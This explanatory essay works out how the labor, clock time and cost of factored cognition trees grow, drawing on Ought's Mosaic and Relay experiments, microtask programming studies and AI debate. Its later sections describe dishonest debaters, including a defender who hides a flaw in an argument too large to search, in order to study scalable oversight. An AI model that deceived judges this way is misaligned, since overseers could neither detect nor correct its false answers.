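# How the work in factored cognition grows as tasks get harder

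## What is counted when a task is split into a tree?

Factored cognition is a way of solving a difficult task by splitting it into small pieces and giving each piece to a worker, human or machine, who does not know the whole task. Much of the interest in it comes from AI alignment research. If many short, readable steps produce the answer to a hard question, people can supervise the steps even when nobody could judge the answer by looking at it. The nonprofit Ought explored the idea first with human workers and later with language models. Ought's project overview, *Factored Cognition*, describes the aim as composing "small and mostly context-free contributions."

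Subquestions may need subquestions of their own, so the pieces form a tree. The tree may grow much faster than the task, which would make the method impractical however good its answers are. How fast it grows depends on what one counts and what one means by a harder task.

### One question and its subquestions

*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), a programming tutorial, gives the example question "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" Its program has a language model break the question into two to five subquestions. In the example run it produces five: what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, what the benefits are and what the side effects are. The model answers each one without seeing the others, then uses the five answers to answer the original question. Its final answer was that the evidence is mixed, whereas without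 the subquestions it had replied that creatine improves cognition in people with dementia.

The top question and its five subquestions form a tree with six nodes. The branching factor is the number of subquestions that one question produces, here five. The depth is the number of levels below the top question, here one. The five subquestions are leaves, meaning the model answers them directly without splitting them further. If each of the five produced another five, the depth would be two, and only those twenty-five new subquestions would be leaves.

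When people do the work, each node is a workspace where one worker handles one question. In Ought's (2018) version, the worker can reply, write notes on a scratchpad or ask subquestions, which go to other people. A limit of perhaps 15 minutes keeps anyone from building a private understanding of the whole problem. Each workspace also has a budget that the worker divides among the subquestions, which caps the size of the tree underneath.

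When a model does the work, the counterpart of a workspace is a call, one use of the model to handle one node. Actual programs don't follow this exactly. The creatine program runs the model twice at every node that it splits, once to get the subquestions and once to get the answer, so its six nodes take seven runs. A full tree of depth two, with 31 nodes, takes 37 runs. There are always fewer than twice as many runs as nodes, so one call per node is a good enough approximation for most purposes.

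Amplification lets an agent answer questions with the help of several copies of itself. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), an expert chose the subquestions, copies of a model in training answered them, and the expert combined the answers. In the experiments, the expert was a hand-written program.

Distillation means training one fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower composite system. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) explain in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that when distillation succeeds, a single call to the model replaces many calls.

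HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealized tree in which a human answers a question by consulting copies of the same setup, so every consultant has consultants too. The definition sets no limit on depth, so anyone who wants to run something like HCH has to cut it off at some depth or approximate it.

### Nodes, labor, clock time and money

A tree can be "big" because it has many nodes, takes a lot of work, takes a long time to return an answer, or costs a lot. It can easily be big in one of these senses but not in another. For example, in a thought experiment from Ought, someone has 15 minutes for a question and can delegate to 100 assistants, each of whom also has 15 minutes and can delegate to 100 more.

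That tree has 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 workspaces. If everyone uses the full quarter of an hour, it takes about 2,525 labor hours, meaning working time summed over all workers. This is more than a year of full-time employment. But suppose that the assistants work at normal human speed and that everyone can hand out all their subquestions at once. Any path from the top to a leaf runs through only three workspaces, so the answer is ready after 45 minutes. One person doing all the workspaces in turn would need 105 days without sleep. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour the bill is about $50,500 in both cases. (In Ought's own version the assistants are fast copies who reply instantly, and the person at the top is done in 15 minutes.)

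Computer scientists call the total amount of computation the work and the longest chain of dependent steps the span. *The Work-Span Cost Model* (Westrick, 2025) bounds the elapsed time for P workers when none of them sits idle while a task is ready. If the work is W and the span is S, the elapsed time is at least the larger of W/P and S, and at most W/P + S. For the tree of 10,101 workspaces, W is 2,525 hours and S is 45 minutes. A hundred workers would need between 25¼ and 26 hours. Ten thousand would need about an hour at most, and adding more workers could not reduce the time below 45 minutes.

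The time saved is often less than this, and sometimes there is none. A parent has to wait for its slowest child. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) studies a tutoring system that runs three AI agents in parallel. Under one service plan, each agent typically took 2.9 to 3.0 seconds, but the whole parallel stage typically took 4.0 seconds.

Coordination can use up the rest. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 354 programming tasks to three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, with and without the option of creating sub-agents that run concurrently. With sub-agents, the agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), depending on the agent. Average running time also rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes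 to rebuild a tool for processing biological sequences. It assigned 22 commands to 20 sub-agents and was still waiting for the whole batch to finish when time ran out, and its program passed 92 of 440 tests. Sub-agents did save time in some cases. Of the 366 cases in which an agent solved a task both with and without them, the concurrent run was faster in 102.

The number of agents running at once also doesn't predict the time saved. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately for ten models that each directed a group of sub-agents. Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, with a moderate number, saved the most time relative to running everything in sequence.

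For models, work is measured in tokens instead of labor hours, and tokens are not proportional to nodes either. The model at a leaf of the creatine tree reads one short question, whereas the model at the top node reads five questions with their answers before it replies. The cost in money is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, which depends on the model. All the runs by Li and colleagues together used 11.2 billion tokens and cost $20,780 at standard rates, a little under $2 per million tokens. A smaller model does not always reduce the total cost, because the model in charge also influences how much work there is. Gao and colleagues found that a small Qwen model in that role often led to higher costs than a much larger one from the same family, and did worse.

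Which quantity matters depends on the use. Someone waiting for an answer cares about elapsed time. Christiano and colleagues point out that when amplification is used as a training method, the copies can run one after another instead of in parallel. Total computation is then the limiting factor.

### Counting the nodes

If every question above the leaves has b subquestions, there is 1 node at the top, then b, then b², and so on down to b^d leaves at depth d. Call the sum N. Multiplying it by b shifts every term down one level, so bN − N leaves only b^(d+1) − 1, and therefore

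N = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

The table shows this for two branching factors and two depths, with 15 minutes of labor per node and the shortest possible clock time, when all subquestions run in parallel.

| Branching factor | Depth | Nodes | Of which leaves | Labor hours | Shortest clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 8 | 3.75 | 1 h |
| 2 | 6 | 127 | 64 | 31.75 | 1 h 45 min |
| 10 | 3 | 1,111 | 1,000 | about 278 | 1 h |
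| 10 | 6 | 1,111,111 | 1,000,000 | about 277,778 | 1 h 45 min |

Three more levels add 45 minutes of elapsed time at either branching factor, but they multiply the labor by about 8.5 when b is 2 and by 1,000 when b is 10. The last row is roughly 139 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Leaves make up just over half of the nodes when b is 2 and nine-tenths when b is 10, so reducing the work per leaf lowers the total most.

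Real trees are less regular. The creatine program specifies two to five subquestions per question, so a tree of depth two can have from 7 to 31 nodes. The formula gives the size of a full tree, or an upper limit on a tree's size if b and d are maximums.

### Three patterns of growth

Depth is in the formula's exponent, so the count grows exponentially with depth. Depth depends on how much smaller the subproblems are than the problem they came from, so the task alone doesn't determine it.

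**Dividing an input into parts.** Suppose that workers keep splitting a text into b equal parts until each part is short enough for one person. If this produces L final parts, the tree has L leaves. Since L = b^d, the formula becomes (bL − 1)/(b − 1), which is roughly proportional to L when L is large. With ten-way splits and 1,000 words per leaf, a text of 100,000 words needs 111 nodes and a text of a million words needs 1,111. The second text is ten times as long, so its tree has about ten times as many nodes, though the depth grows only from two to three. Recursive summarization of books follows this pattern.

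The growth stays linear only if the parts don't overlap. Evans and colleagues use the example of 384 × 19, which splits into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and so on down to single digits. Every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other, which takes 6 single-digit products here and n² for two n-digit numbers, so doubling the length of both numbers quadruples the work.

**Replacing a problem by several slightly smaller ones.** One of the test tasks of Christiano and colleagues uses a table with a value for every string of six binary digits. The task is to sum the values of all strings that match a pattern with some digits left open. The question splits into two subquestions, one with the first open digit set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and their answers are added. Each subquestion has one open digit fewer than its parent, so the number of nodes for w open digits is N(w)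 = 1 + 2N(w − 1), with N(0) = 1, which gives N(w) = 2^(w+1) − 1. Six open digits take 127 nodes, and each further digit would roughly double the tree. The branching factor is the same as when a worker cuts a text in half, but the growth is exponential because the depth equals the size of the problem instead of its logarithm.

Some tasks split into a chain of single steps. For example, to find the distance between two points in a network, one can find the first point on the route and then ask for the distance from there. If finding the next point counts as one step, a route of s steps takes s nodes. (This simplifies another decomposition by Christiano and colleagues.) The branching factor is 1, so the node formula would divide by zero, but the sum it comes from is d + 1, where d is the depth.

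Splitting a task into a chain can take less total work than splitting it into a balanced tree, but it takes longer to finish. Westrick adds up a list of numbers by repeatedly halving it, which for 1,024 numbers gives a tree of 2,047 nodes on 11 levels. Ought also shows a version that goes through the list one number at a time. It has about half as many nodes, but each has to wait for the one below it, so the chain is over a thousand steps long.

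A tree can have the same shape as the halved list but still have to be worked through in sequence, like the chain. One task from Christiano and colleagues is to apply a reshuffling of elements k times to one element. The decomposition applies it k/2 times, then k/2 more times to the result. For k = 32 this gives 63 nodes on six levels, but at every level the second half cannot start until the first half is done, so extra workers don't help.

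### What "harder" can mean

Tasks can get harder by having longer inputs, requiring more reasoning steps, or taking an expert more time. The same tree may grow slowly with one of these measures and very quickly with another.

In Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one, and the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves. In the method of *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a separate agent makes each move, so the number of subtasks equals the number of steps. That number grows exponentially with the number of disks, from 1,023 at ten disks to 1,048,575 at twenty. Checkers Jumping, which *LEAD* (2026) uses alongside Hanoi, has two blocks of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so going from ten to twenty pieces a side raises the number of moves only from 120 to 440. Reporting only that both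 puzzles doubled in size, or only that both solutions are linear in steps, would hide how differently they scale.

Likewise, the tree for the task with the open digits grows exponentially with the number of open digits and linearly with the number of table entries to add up, which is 64 when all six digits are open.

Expert time is the scale people usually care about, but it is the least informative about the shape of the tree. Li and colleagues observe that a programming task can become harder because one core component takes more effort, or because other components have to wait for it. The total work then increases while the number of independent subtasks stays the same. Expert time can also leave out most of the labor. Ought considers a problem from the middle of a math textbook. A reader who has worked through the first half has already learned concepts and habits from many easier problems,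 and might need only a few minutes. Workers with 15 minutes each and no such background have to reconstruct what they need from the earlier chapters, all inside the tree. Two tasks that take an expert equally long can therefore need trees of very different sizes.

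## How many hours did people need to answer questions through a tree?

The most direct figures on human labor in question trees come from seven small online sessions that Ought held in late 2018 and called exploratory. Ought's staff also estimated how long one person would need to answer the same questions, so we can roughly calculate how many times as long the trees took.

### The Mosaic sessions

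Mosaic is a web app in which people work through such a tree, one workspace at a time. Ought ran about one hour-long session a week, with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including some time discussing strategy. In all but one session, the top-level questions were reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. In all but the last session, participants had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

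Reading questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours when participants split them up. That is between 6 times as long (1 hour against 10 minutes) and 24 times as long (2 hours against 5 minutes), or 12 times if the questions that were quickest for one person were also quickest when split up. These factors are lower bounds, because Ought wrote "at least", and they are partly guesses, because participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted before the hour was up.

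Ought did not state whether the 1 to 2 hours are labor hours or clock time. If they are labor hours, a question took the equivalent of 40 to 80 full visits to a 90-second workspace, and the factor of 12 is correct. If they are clock time, the labor depends on how many people were working on the same question. In the second session participants had five top-level questions, and Mosaic's scheduler is meant to spread the work evenly over them. With 7 to 10 people, that would be 1.4 to 2 labor hours per question for each hour of clock time. A question would then have taken 1.4 to 4 labor hours, or 8 to 48 times as long as one person needs. If everyone had worked on a single question throughout, it would have taken 7 to 20 labor hours.

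It's unclear from the context whether the 1 to 2 hours per question are clock time or labor hours. Ought blamed the one-hour limit for the unfinished questions, which suggests clock time. But five questions at 1 to 2 labor hours each could also have used up all the work 7 to 10 people can do in an hour, especially with breaks for discussion. These figures support only a rough estimate of ten times the labor, possibly several times more.

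The figure also comes from beginners. Ought was confident that the same participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and more total time per question, and judged factored cognition to be "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" so far. On the other hand, SAT passages are short, and most participants could have answered the questions without help. The sessions don't show what the factor would be for a question that takes an expert a week.

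### Time budgets, character limits and oracles

Most of Mosaic's later features were attempts to handle the size of the trees or the side effects of keeping the pieces small. Ought first expected a human manager to assign the workspaces, but this was harder than it had thought, so it used a scheduler instead. The scheduler kept two people from working on the same workspace and made sure subquestions were finished before their parents.

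The budget that workers divide among their subquestions was another of these features. Mosaic measures it in time, so a budget of two hours at the top limits the whole tree to two hours of labor, whatever its shape. But someone has to decide how much time a subquestion deserves before anyone has looked into it. Participants also had no settled norm for whether to use all the time their part of the tree had or give back what they couldn't use well.

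Short time limits forced people to split their questions, but Ought noticed that the frantic pace might be making the problems unnecessarily hard. It became more optimistic about limiting text instead, for example to 400 characters read and 400 characters written per workspace. A participant who can read only 400 characters can't take in the whole passage, but has time to think about the part they see. But a character limit alone doesn't limit labor hours.

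Oracles were meant to reduce the number of hours needed. An oracle is a participant who has the full background information and an unlimited budget. The oracle directly answers the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting works, usually because everyone can see that they could be split successfully, and leaves the doubtful ones to the other participants.

The saving can be large. A full tree with a branching factor of 3 and a depth of 4 has 121 nodes. Each of the three subquestions at the first level has 39 nodes below it. If an oracle answers two of these subquestions, the nodes below them disappear and 43 nodes remain. If an oracle also answers two of the three subquestions at every later split, the tree shrinks to 13 nodes, with the top question and three nodes at each of the four levels. The tree's size then grows in proportion to its depth instead of exponentially.

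Using an oracle makes an experiment practical, but the experiment's hours no longer show how long the method itself would take. The oracle knows the passage, so its two-minute answer may replace an hour of work by people who don't. An experiment with oracles can show that the hard steps are possible, but to work out how many hours a real tree would take, one would have to estimate the work in all the subtrees that nobody built.

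By 2019 Ought had drawn a general conclusion: factored generation, meaning splitting up the work of producing an answer, "requires extremely large trees of work" for tasks of any interesting complexity. It gave no node count, and the experience behind the statement was "a few experiments", so this is a practitioner's judgment and not a measured growth rate. It was still enough to help change the research program. Since oracles were standing in for whole subtrees anyway, the remaining question was which subtree to expand, and Ought considered leaving that choice to an adversary who wins by finding a case where the splitting fails. That is already close to factored evaluation, in which workers judge answers that someone else produced, and Ought switched to it in March 2019. (Those trees grew large too, and one was still unfinished after two months.)

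A large tree can require many people as well as many hours. Someone who has worked on one workspace may have learned too much about the passage to work on others, if the experiment depends on workers lacking context. One outside observer roughly estimated that running such experiments at scale would take between 600 and 36,000 users, if each tree had to be finished within three hours at any time of the day or week. The estimate assumed that a tree has 15 to 300 workspaces and that one person could work on 10 to 70 percent of them without picking up the context. The observer called the inputs sloppy.

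### Relay: a chain instead of a tree

In Relay, Ought's other experiment of 2018, people worked on a problem one after another, without a tree. Each person had ten minutes, using a shared document for notes and an editor for code, and then handed both to the next person. The software didn't enforce a strategy, because Ought wanted to see what strategies participants would come up with themselves.

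The problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. A simple one asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The problems in Relay would have taken one of the players, working alone, 20 to 90 minutes each.

As of December 2018, Ought counted 98 users, 281 attempts on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work and 4 solved problems. The final count was 103 volunteers and 48 hours, still with 4 problems solved.

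Four out of 40 is a better result than it seems, partly because many chains ended before anyone could have expected an answer. Problems got seven turns on average, or 70 minutes, which is within the range for one person working alone, but fifteen got fewer than five turns, so at most 40 minutes each. Skill also varied a lot, and some players could not have solved these problems in any format.

Individual chains are more informative than the total:

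- Players solved *Prize Strings* in three turns, so in half an hour at most. That is no slower than working alone.
- *A Scoop of Blancmange* had 13 attempts, a little over two hours of work, and ended with an answer that was off by one part in the eighth decimal place. Project Euler did not accept it.
- *Pandigital Step Numbers* had the longest chain, with 41 players and nearly seven hours. That is more than four times the upper end of the range for one person, and the answer was still wrong. A mistake in a single line of code had survived to the last player, probably because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find the bug.

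Some of the players' tactics were meant to make the next turn easier. They restated the problem in simpler terms, wrote tests for parts of the program, kept a list of next steps, and labeled notes so that later players could skip them. All of this took time away from solving the problem, and people needed several attempts to learn that making a small contribution and leaving a tidy document worked better than rushing for the answer.

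### Was ten minutes too short?

Before the first game, one alignment researcher predicted that ten-minute turns would be nearly hopeless for one of the harder puzzles. The researcher guessed that it would take more than 50 times as long this way, or over 250 labor hours (1,500 turns). A 45-minute problem seemed much more doable, since people should be able to explain the approach in less than ten minutes. In hindsight, the researcher would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even with somewhat harder problems.

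A player's recollections support this. On some problems, the player could catch up quickly. Others came with a ten-page document that took the entire turn to read and had no clear next step. The best turns were when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that the player could do without understanding the puzzle.

Other people in the debate think that turn length is a side issue. One engineer argued from experience that ten people designing a product have to keep explaining things to each other until their understanding overlaps heavily, and that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely. On this view, experience in companies had already shown that people are bad at splitting up cognitive work, and Relay only confirmed it. The reply was that the players could probably have done much better with a protocol agreed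 in advance. This takes a lot of effort for people, because each of them has to learn the protocol, but for copies of one AI model it has to be worked out only once.

The results from Relay don't show which view is right, because Ought never varied the length of a turn or timed comparable players working alone on the same problems. But some arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on.

### The cost of getting oriented

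Suppose a task needs T minutes of actual progress. Each worker spends c minutes getting oriented and then makes t minutes of progress. The task takes T/t workers, and each of them works for t + c minutes, so the total labor is T(t + c)/t. Splitting the task has multiplied the labor by

(t + c)/t = 1 + c/t.

If each worker has a fixed time limit, t is that limit minus c. The table gives the multiplier for Mosaic's limit of 90 seconds, Relay's of ten minutes and the proposed 30 minutes, at four assumed values of c.

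| Limit per worker | c = 30 seconds | c = 1 minute | c = 5 minutes | c = 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 1.5 | 3 | no progress | no progress |
| 10 minutes | 1.05 | 1.11 | 2 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.2 | 1.36 |

(Someone working alone also has to get oriented once, so the comparison with a single worker is slightly more favorable. For an hour of progress with c = 5, ten-minute turns take 120 minutes of labor and one person takes 65, a factor of 1.85 instead of 2.)

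Tripling the turn from ten to 30 minutes saves little labor if orientation takes one minute, but cuts labor by nearly three-quarters if orientation takes eight. So people who disagree about whether ten minutes was too short may just be assuming different values of c, which depends on the problem and on how good the notes are.

For orientation alone to produce Mosaic's factor of 12 with a 90-second limit, t in the formula would have to be 7.5 seconds and c would have to be 82.5. Reading a question doesn't take that long, so c must also include writing subquestions, making sense of the answers, and probably some duplicated work, which means that much of the overhead in a tree comes from splitting up the question.

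The formula also assumes that c is the same for everyone, which is reasonable for a tree, where each worker sees only one question and a limited amount of text. In a chain, c can grow with every turn because there is more to read. Suppose getting oriented takes two minutes at first, and each ten-minute turn adds half a minute of reading for everyone who comes later. The first player makes eight minutes of progress, the second 7.5, and the seventeenth none. The whole chain makes 68 minutes of progress, so it can never solve a problem that needs more, however many players join. With 30-minute turns that each add three times as much reading, the total is about 275 minutes. These numbers are invented, but they show how longer turns can help when extra players can't. They also show why tidying up was worth the time, since shorter notes raise the limit.

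It is hard to say how large c is in ordinary work, but missing context can add a lot of time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve issues in a code repository as the people who maintain it. The contractors were slower because they didn't know the code, not because the work was split into small pieces. A maintainer can often guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs in the same package.

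### Programs written in small pieces

Most later experiments that report hours are in microtask programming, where developers who don't know a project complete short, self-contained pieces of it. This setup is more lenient than Ought's because the workers can do many pieces in a row, they know roughly what they are building, and someone else has already done most of the splitting.

In *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019), participants worked for 31.5 hours in total. They spent 21 of those hours on pieces they submitted and the rest on learning the environment, a survey, and pieces they skipped. They took 24 minutes on average to submit a first piece, although the median piece took only 3 or 4 minutes. According to the project page, George Mason University's *Microtask Programming*, the crowd completed 350 pieces and wrote 13 functions with four defects. That is about 5.4 minutes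 of labor per piece, or 3.6 counting only the time on submitted work. If every piece had gone to a new person, as a strict version of factored cognition might require, each would have taken about 24 minutes to submit.

In *A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming*, Aghayi and LaToza (2022) made the comparison that Relay lacked. They randomly assigned 28 developers to work alone or in one of two groups of seven, and gave everyone 205 minutes to build the same service for an online shop. A test suite checked for 39 behaviors. Developers working alone got an average of 5.28 right, and the groups averaged 29.5. Each correct behavior took about 39 person-minutes alone and 49 in a group, so splitting the work increased the labor per behavior by roughly a quarter.

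The groups spent 40 percent of their time on things other than writing or reviewing code, such as reading messages, answering questions and switching between pieces. They also undid much of each other's work, and only 54 percent of the code they submitted was still there at the end. The orientation formula leaves out this rework, since it assumes all progress is kept.

A quarter more labor is far less than Mosaic's factor of about 12. One reason is that the developers working alone also needed a lot of time to get oriented. They faced an unfamiliar codebase of 2,035 lines and took 164 minutes to finish their first task, while group members, who saw one function at a time, took 44. The group members' first tasks were also much smaller, at seven lines of code compared with 51. In a project lasting months, a single developer would need to get oriented only once and would do far more work afterwards,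 so the comparison would probably look worse for the groups. Aghayi and LaToza also didn't count the time it took to prepare the task descriptions.

That preparation can be most of the work. In *How many pomodoros do professional engineers need to complete a microtask*, Saito, Iimura and colleagues (2024) followed two commercial projects with 17 professional engineers, eight freelancers and nine employees. In the freelancers' project, the average piece took 83 minutes for user interfaces and 31 minutes for the code behind them. In the employees' project, it took 74 minutes. About 80 percent of the attempts were done within two hours. These pieces are much longer than Ought's, but one employee still found them too small and complained of "many split losses." The employees cancelled 27 of their 58 attempts. At 74 minutes each, 58 attempts come to about 72 hours for 31 finished pieces, or 2.3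 hours per piece. The times come from ticket records, so they may include breaks.

In the freelancers' project, two full-time staff members spent two weeks on the design before the first piece was available. That is 160 labor hours at 40 hours a week, while all the freelancers' attempts at writing code took about 55. We can't calculate a multiplier from this, because some of the design work would have been necessary anyway and Saito and colleagues did not have anyone build the same software without splitting it. In Mosaic, however, the participants had to do the splitting themselves, in 90-second visits and without having read the passage, and their hours include that work.

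## Does checking an answer take a smaller tree than producing it?

Checking an answer is often much easier than coming up with it. To check a completed Sudoku, one looks at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, so a tree with 27 leaves is enough however hard the puzzle was. Ought gave this as one reason for switching to factored evaluation in 2019, alongside the size of the trees in factored generation. It also saw no point in rebuilding answers from small pieces if experts or ordinary trained models could already produce good ones. Another reason was that factored generation only gives a model examples to imitate, whereas factored evaluation judges which of two answers is better, and trainers can use that judgment directly as a reward.

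The tree can also be smaller because someone who already knows the answer can pick the best way to explain it. A person trying to find out whether there are infinitely many prime numbers may ask many subquestions that lead nowhere, while someone who knows Euclid's proof needs only one main step, which is to multiply all the primes on any finite list and add one. The result has a prime factor that isn't on the list.

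### Judges who couldn't read the text

Ought's new experiments tested whether checking is also easier for questions about what a text means. A typical top-level question was what a music reviewer thinks of the album. Two experts read the whole review and each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to get a wrong but plausible answer accepted. The judge choosing between them could read at most 650 characters, too few to cover the review, and could ask the experts up to six questions. Each question restarted the game with a different judge, who had to decide which expert's reply was honest. A branch ended when a judge chose without asking anything. The experts could lie about everything except quotes and their positions in the text.

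If every judge uses all six questions, a tree of depth two needs 43 judges, one of depth three needs 259, and one of depth four needs 1,555. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working over 150 hours a week in total on the experiments, three times as many hours as all the Mosaic sessions of 2018 combined.

Ought's self-described extreme example, the tree still unfinished after more than two months, had 42 subquestions, and 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments. Ought didn't describe the tree's shape, but it may have been shallow, since a full tree of depth two with six questions per judge has 42 subquestions. The 195 assignments come to about 4.5 per question, which makes sense if two experts reply to each question and the judge returns after asking subquestions. Even at half an hour per assignment, the work would total under 100 labor hours, so most of the two months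 was probably spent waiting.

### One path instead of the whole tree

Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch so that trees could be finished. The two experts agree on a single path to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else. A judge may still ask six questions, but at most one of them leads to another judge. A tree of depth three needs 4 judges instead of 259, and each further level adds one more.

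The same idea is behind AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. In the recursive form of debate, one model (here called the defender) supports its answer with several subclaims. An opposing model, the critic, picks one to dispute, and the defender supports it with further subclaims. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a human judge to check.

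For example, suppose the branching factor b is 5 and the depth d is 6. The full argument has 5⁶ = 15,625 leaves. A judge who follows one path inspects 6 steps, each consisting of a claim and its five subclaims. At 15 minutes per step or leaf, the path takes 1.5 hours and the leaves take about 3,906 hours. A seventh level would add 15 minutes to the path and multiply the work on the leaves by five.

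The judge can skip the rest of the tree only because the critic is assumed to know where the problem is. If one leaf is wrong and the critic has to guess, each debate has a 1 in 15,625 chance of reaching it. Catching the error once would then take 15,625 debates on average, so the judge would no longer save any work. The most important condition is therefore that someone can find the flawed branch and has a reason to point to it.

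The argument must also be structured so that whenever a claim is false, either one of its subclaims or the inference from them is wrong. The critic must be allowed to attack the inference as well as the subclaims, and the judge must be able to recognize the error at the end of the path without having seen the rest of the argument.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that these conditions will hold in practice. Debate requires two equally able models, one of them truthful, and they find the assumption of truthfulness especially worrying. It depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true for a given question.

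### Can judges recognize a bad step?

Ought (2020) used very small arguments to test the last condition, that judges can recognize an error without seeing the rest of the argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with quotes or with subclaims backed by their own quotes. Another expert added quotes as rebuttals. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the claim was given the evidence. An argument counted as valid only if every step passed, so the experiment checked whole trees rather than single paths.

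The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. Judges who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotes, they accepted 11 arguments, 10 of them for true claims, but rejected the other 14 arguments for true claims. They judged 69 percent of the arguments correctly. These figures are favorable because Ought chose the rule for combining the judgments after seeing the data. Under two other rules, only 60 percent of the accepted claims were true.

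Deeper arguments took many more judgments and improved accuracy little, if at all. Arguments with only quotes took about 7 judgments each, and arguments with subclaims took about 32, because they had 4.2 steps on average and several people judged each step. Accuracy rose from 65 to 69 percent, which Ought didn't consider evidence of a real difference.

Many of the errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The reviewer had called the characters "kids" and "brats" but meant immature adults. The evidence for this was spread over the review, so it didn't fit in the rebuttal, which could only be a short quote. Steps were also still too complex in eight of the nine arguments that judges wrongly accepted under one of the rules. Ought suggested simpler steps, which would require larger trees. The tree size needed therefore depends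 partly on how reliable the judges are.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Even a perfect judge doesn't help if the critic can't find the error. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. A dishonest defender makes a large argument that contains a flaw, but neither side can say where it is.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each, and the defender claims the number is prime. A standard test quickly shows that this is false, so both the defender and the critic know that any argument for it must be flawed. The defender then splits the possible factors up to 300 digits into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic has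 to choose the interval that does contain one, then one of ten smaller intervals within it, and so on.

The path has only about 300 levels, and the judge could easily check the division at the end. But the tree has about 10³⁰⁰ leaves, and choosing the right path amounts to factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. The defender therefore wins almost every time with very little work.

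Letting the critic win by saying there must be an error somewhere wouldn't solve this. A dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument, and the judge would have to search the tree to tell the two cases apart.

### Writing out every step

One reply is to allow only arguments that the defender can write out in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a procedure with T steps that people could check completely given enough time. The defender carries it out and records every step. The critic reads the record and points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The trick with the prime factors no longer works, because the defender would have to write down 10³⁰⁰ leaves.

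The simplest version requires cross-examination, in which the judge can question copies of a debater that haven't seen the rest of the debate. This prevents a defender from adapting its account to what the critic has just said. Without cross-examination, the defender states what the computation looks like halfway through, and the critic picks the half it thinks contains an error. They repeat this with the chosen half until one step is left, which takes 14 rounds for 15,625 steps.

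The table gives the bounds up to constant factors. S is the memory the procedure needs, and l is the length of a question to a human. K measures how sensitive the result is to human answers. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K times that amount.

| Version | Work of the honest debater | Judge's time | Human judgments |
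|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human answers, no cross-examination | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Fixed human answers, cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Varying human answers, cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The last row is for questions on which people disagree. For example, a defender reviewing studies on caffeine and learning leaves one out and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a serious flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if roughly three-quarters of them find such a flaw. K can be as large as T, and then checking saves nothing. The savings are real only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, which is 125 for 15,625 steps.

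A constant number of judgments can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge sample the disputed answer about 20 million times. Its constants come from the proof, and far fewer samples would probably be enough in practice, but measuring a probability precisely takes many judgments under any protocol.

In all three versions, the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and does only a little more work than carrying out the procedure once. So people don't have to work through most of the tree, but the models still build all of it. The models must also predict human judgments very accurately at every step. The method doesn't apply if the full argument is too long to write down, a case Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open.

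*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) shows that a judge can decide a debate about a computation of s elementary logical operations by inspecting only log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits. Twenty of them give the address of the operation that the critic disputes, and the other three are its output and two inputs. But the result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find the error and obfuscated arguments aren't an obstacle. Whether debates between real language models are this efficient is still an open question.

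### Estimating where the flaw might be

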